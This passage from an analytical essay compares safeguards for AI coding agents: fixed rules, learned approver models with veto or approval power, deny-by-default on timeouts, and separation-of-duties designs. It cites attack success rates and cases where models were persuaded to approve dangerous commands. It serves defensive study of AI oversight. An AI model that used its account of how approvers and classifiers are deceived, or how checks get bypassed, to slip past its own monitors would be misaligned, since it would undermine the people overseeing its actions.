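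More importantly, a deceived judge could do little damage. Three of the judge's 23 cases were harmless commands that it released, so at most 20 were dangerous. Approving all of them would have raised the number of missed dangerous commands from 53 to at most 73. The judge also could not reduce the original 53 misses, because the fixed rules had already let those commands through.

Let L be the commands the rules allow outright, M the doubtful ones they pass to the judge, and A(J) those the judge would accept. The system allows

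L ∪ (M ∩ A(J)).

The judge is a learned approver compared with a policy that allows only L, but it holds only a veto compared with one that allows everything in L and M. The same is true of any learned approver that works inside a fixed outer limit. Whether its authority is acceptable therefore depends largely on whether the people who set that limit could tolerate everything inside it.

Mistakes are more tolerable if they can be reversed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approvers in an environment that undoes the effects of a blocked command and gives the agent the reason for the block. Undoing effects works for changes to files, but not for an email that a client has already read.

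### Requests that nobody answers

A system that asks for approval also needs a rule for what happens when no answer comes. One Claude Code mode denies every action that would otherwise prompt the user. Unattended runs behave similarly unless a developer has arranged approvals in advance. In auto mode, Claude Code blocks the action if the classifier returns no verdict. In Codex, the agent is told that a timeout does not prove the action was unsafe, which may stop it from abandoning harmless work.

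Denial by default fits the one-way rule, because neither a crash nor an absent user can add a permission. It works well for a nightly job that can wait until morning, but badly for the urgent actions discussed earlier.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a stricter version of this arrangement. One component proposes an action, fixed code judges it, another component runs it and a fourth audits the records. Each approval works once and applies only to the exact file that the code checked, so an agent can't get a harmless script approved and then replace it. The attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, although much of the final improvement came from adding a sandbox. The system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. It denies requests to leave the sandbox unless a user is present to decide, and Jing warns that people can be persuaded too.

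### The dispute over strict one-directionality

Supporters of a strict rule can point to how easily models grant permission. Jing told three language models to require explicit approval before dangerous operations, then asked them to judge 150 cases. They permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones, and their answers often changed when they were asked the same question five times. These were general models with a short instruction, so a purpose-built classifier should do better, but a persuasive phrase doesn't make a fixed gate more permissive. Jing notes that a security standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit, requires ordinary code rather than the model to enforce access decisions.

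Scale strengthens this argument. A careless user endangers mainly their own projects, while one company's classifier may approve actions for many customers. Anyone who finds a reliable way to deceive the classifier can use it against all of those customers. The approving model may also have the same weaknesses as the agent. In the versions Yang and colleagues tested, Qwen Code used the same model for both.

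The tester study also supports the strict rule, since people working alongside a classifier that could veto blocked slightly more than the classifier alone. Supporters of the rule can fairly ask why a company should give a model the power to approve when nearly all the measured safety came from its power to refuse.

The best argument for letting a second model approve requests is that a veto can reduce the number people have to approve only by refusing some. In OpenAI's example, a reviewer with only a veto would have stopped 7 of the 720 requests and left 713 for the user. Users who face that many prompts write broad rules or turn the checks off, and the system then permits more than one with a learned approver would.

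The strict design would block fewer dangerous commands than auto mode if more than about one user in 157 bypassed all checks because of the prompts. This assumes that nobody bypasses auto mode and that the study's tester figures hold in real use. If a share b of users bypass the checks, the strict design blocks (1 − b) × 943 of every 1,053 dangerous commands and auto mode blocks 937, so the strict design does worse once b exceeds 6/943. If a quarter of users bypassed the checks, the strict design would block 67% of dangerous commands and auto mode would block 89%.

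An employer can avoid much of this problem by disabling the bypass for all its staff, which Claude Code permits. They would still be tired of prompts, but they couldn't remove the classifier's veto. A company that sells to individuals has less control, because an annoyed customer can choose a different product.

A larger sandbox and additional narrow rules would also reduce the number of prompts without giving a model any power to approve. OpenAI recommends this even to customers who use Auto-review. It works for predictable tasks such as running a project's tests, but people can't list every harmless command in advance, so some requests will always need a decision. Asking people less often may not be enough to make them careful, since the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands they saw even early in their sessions.
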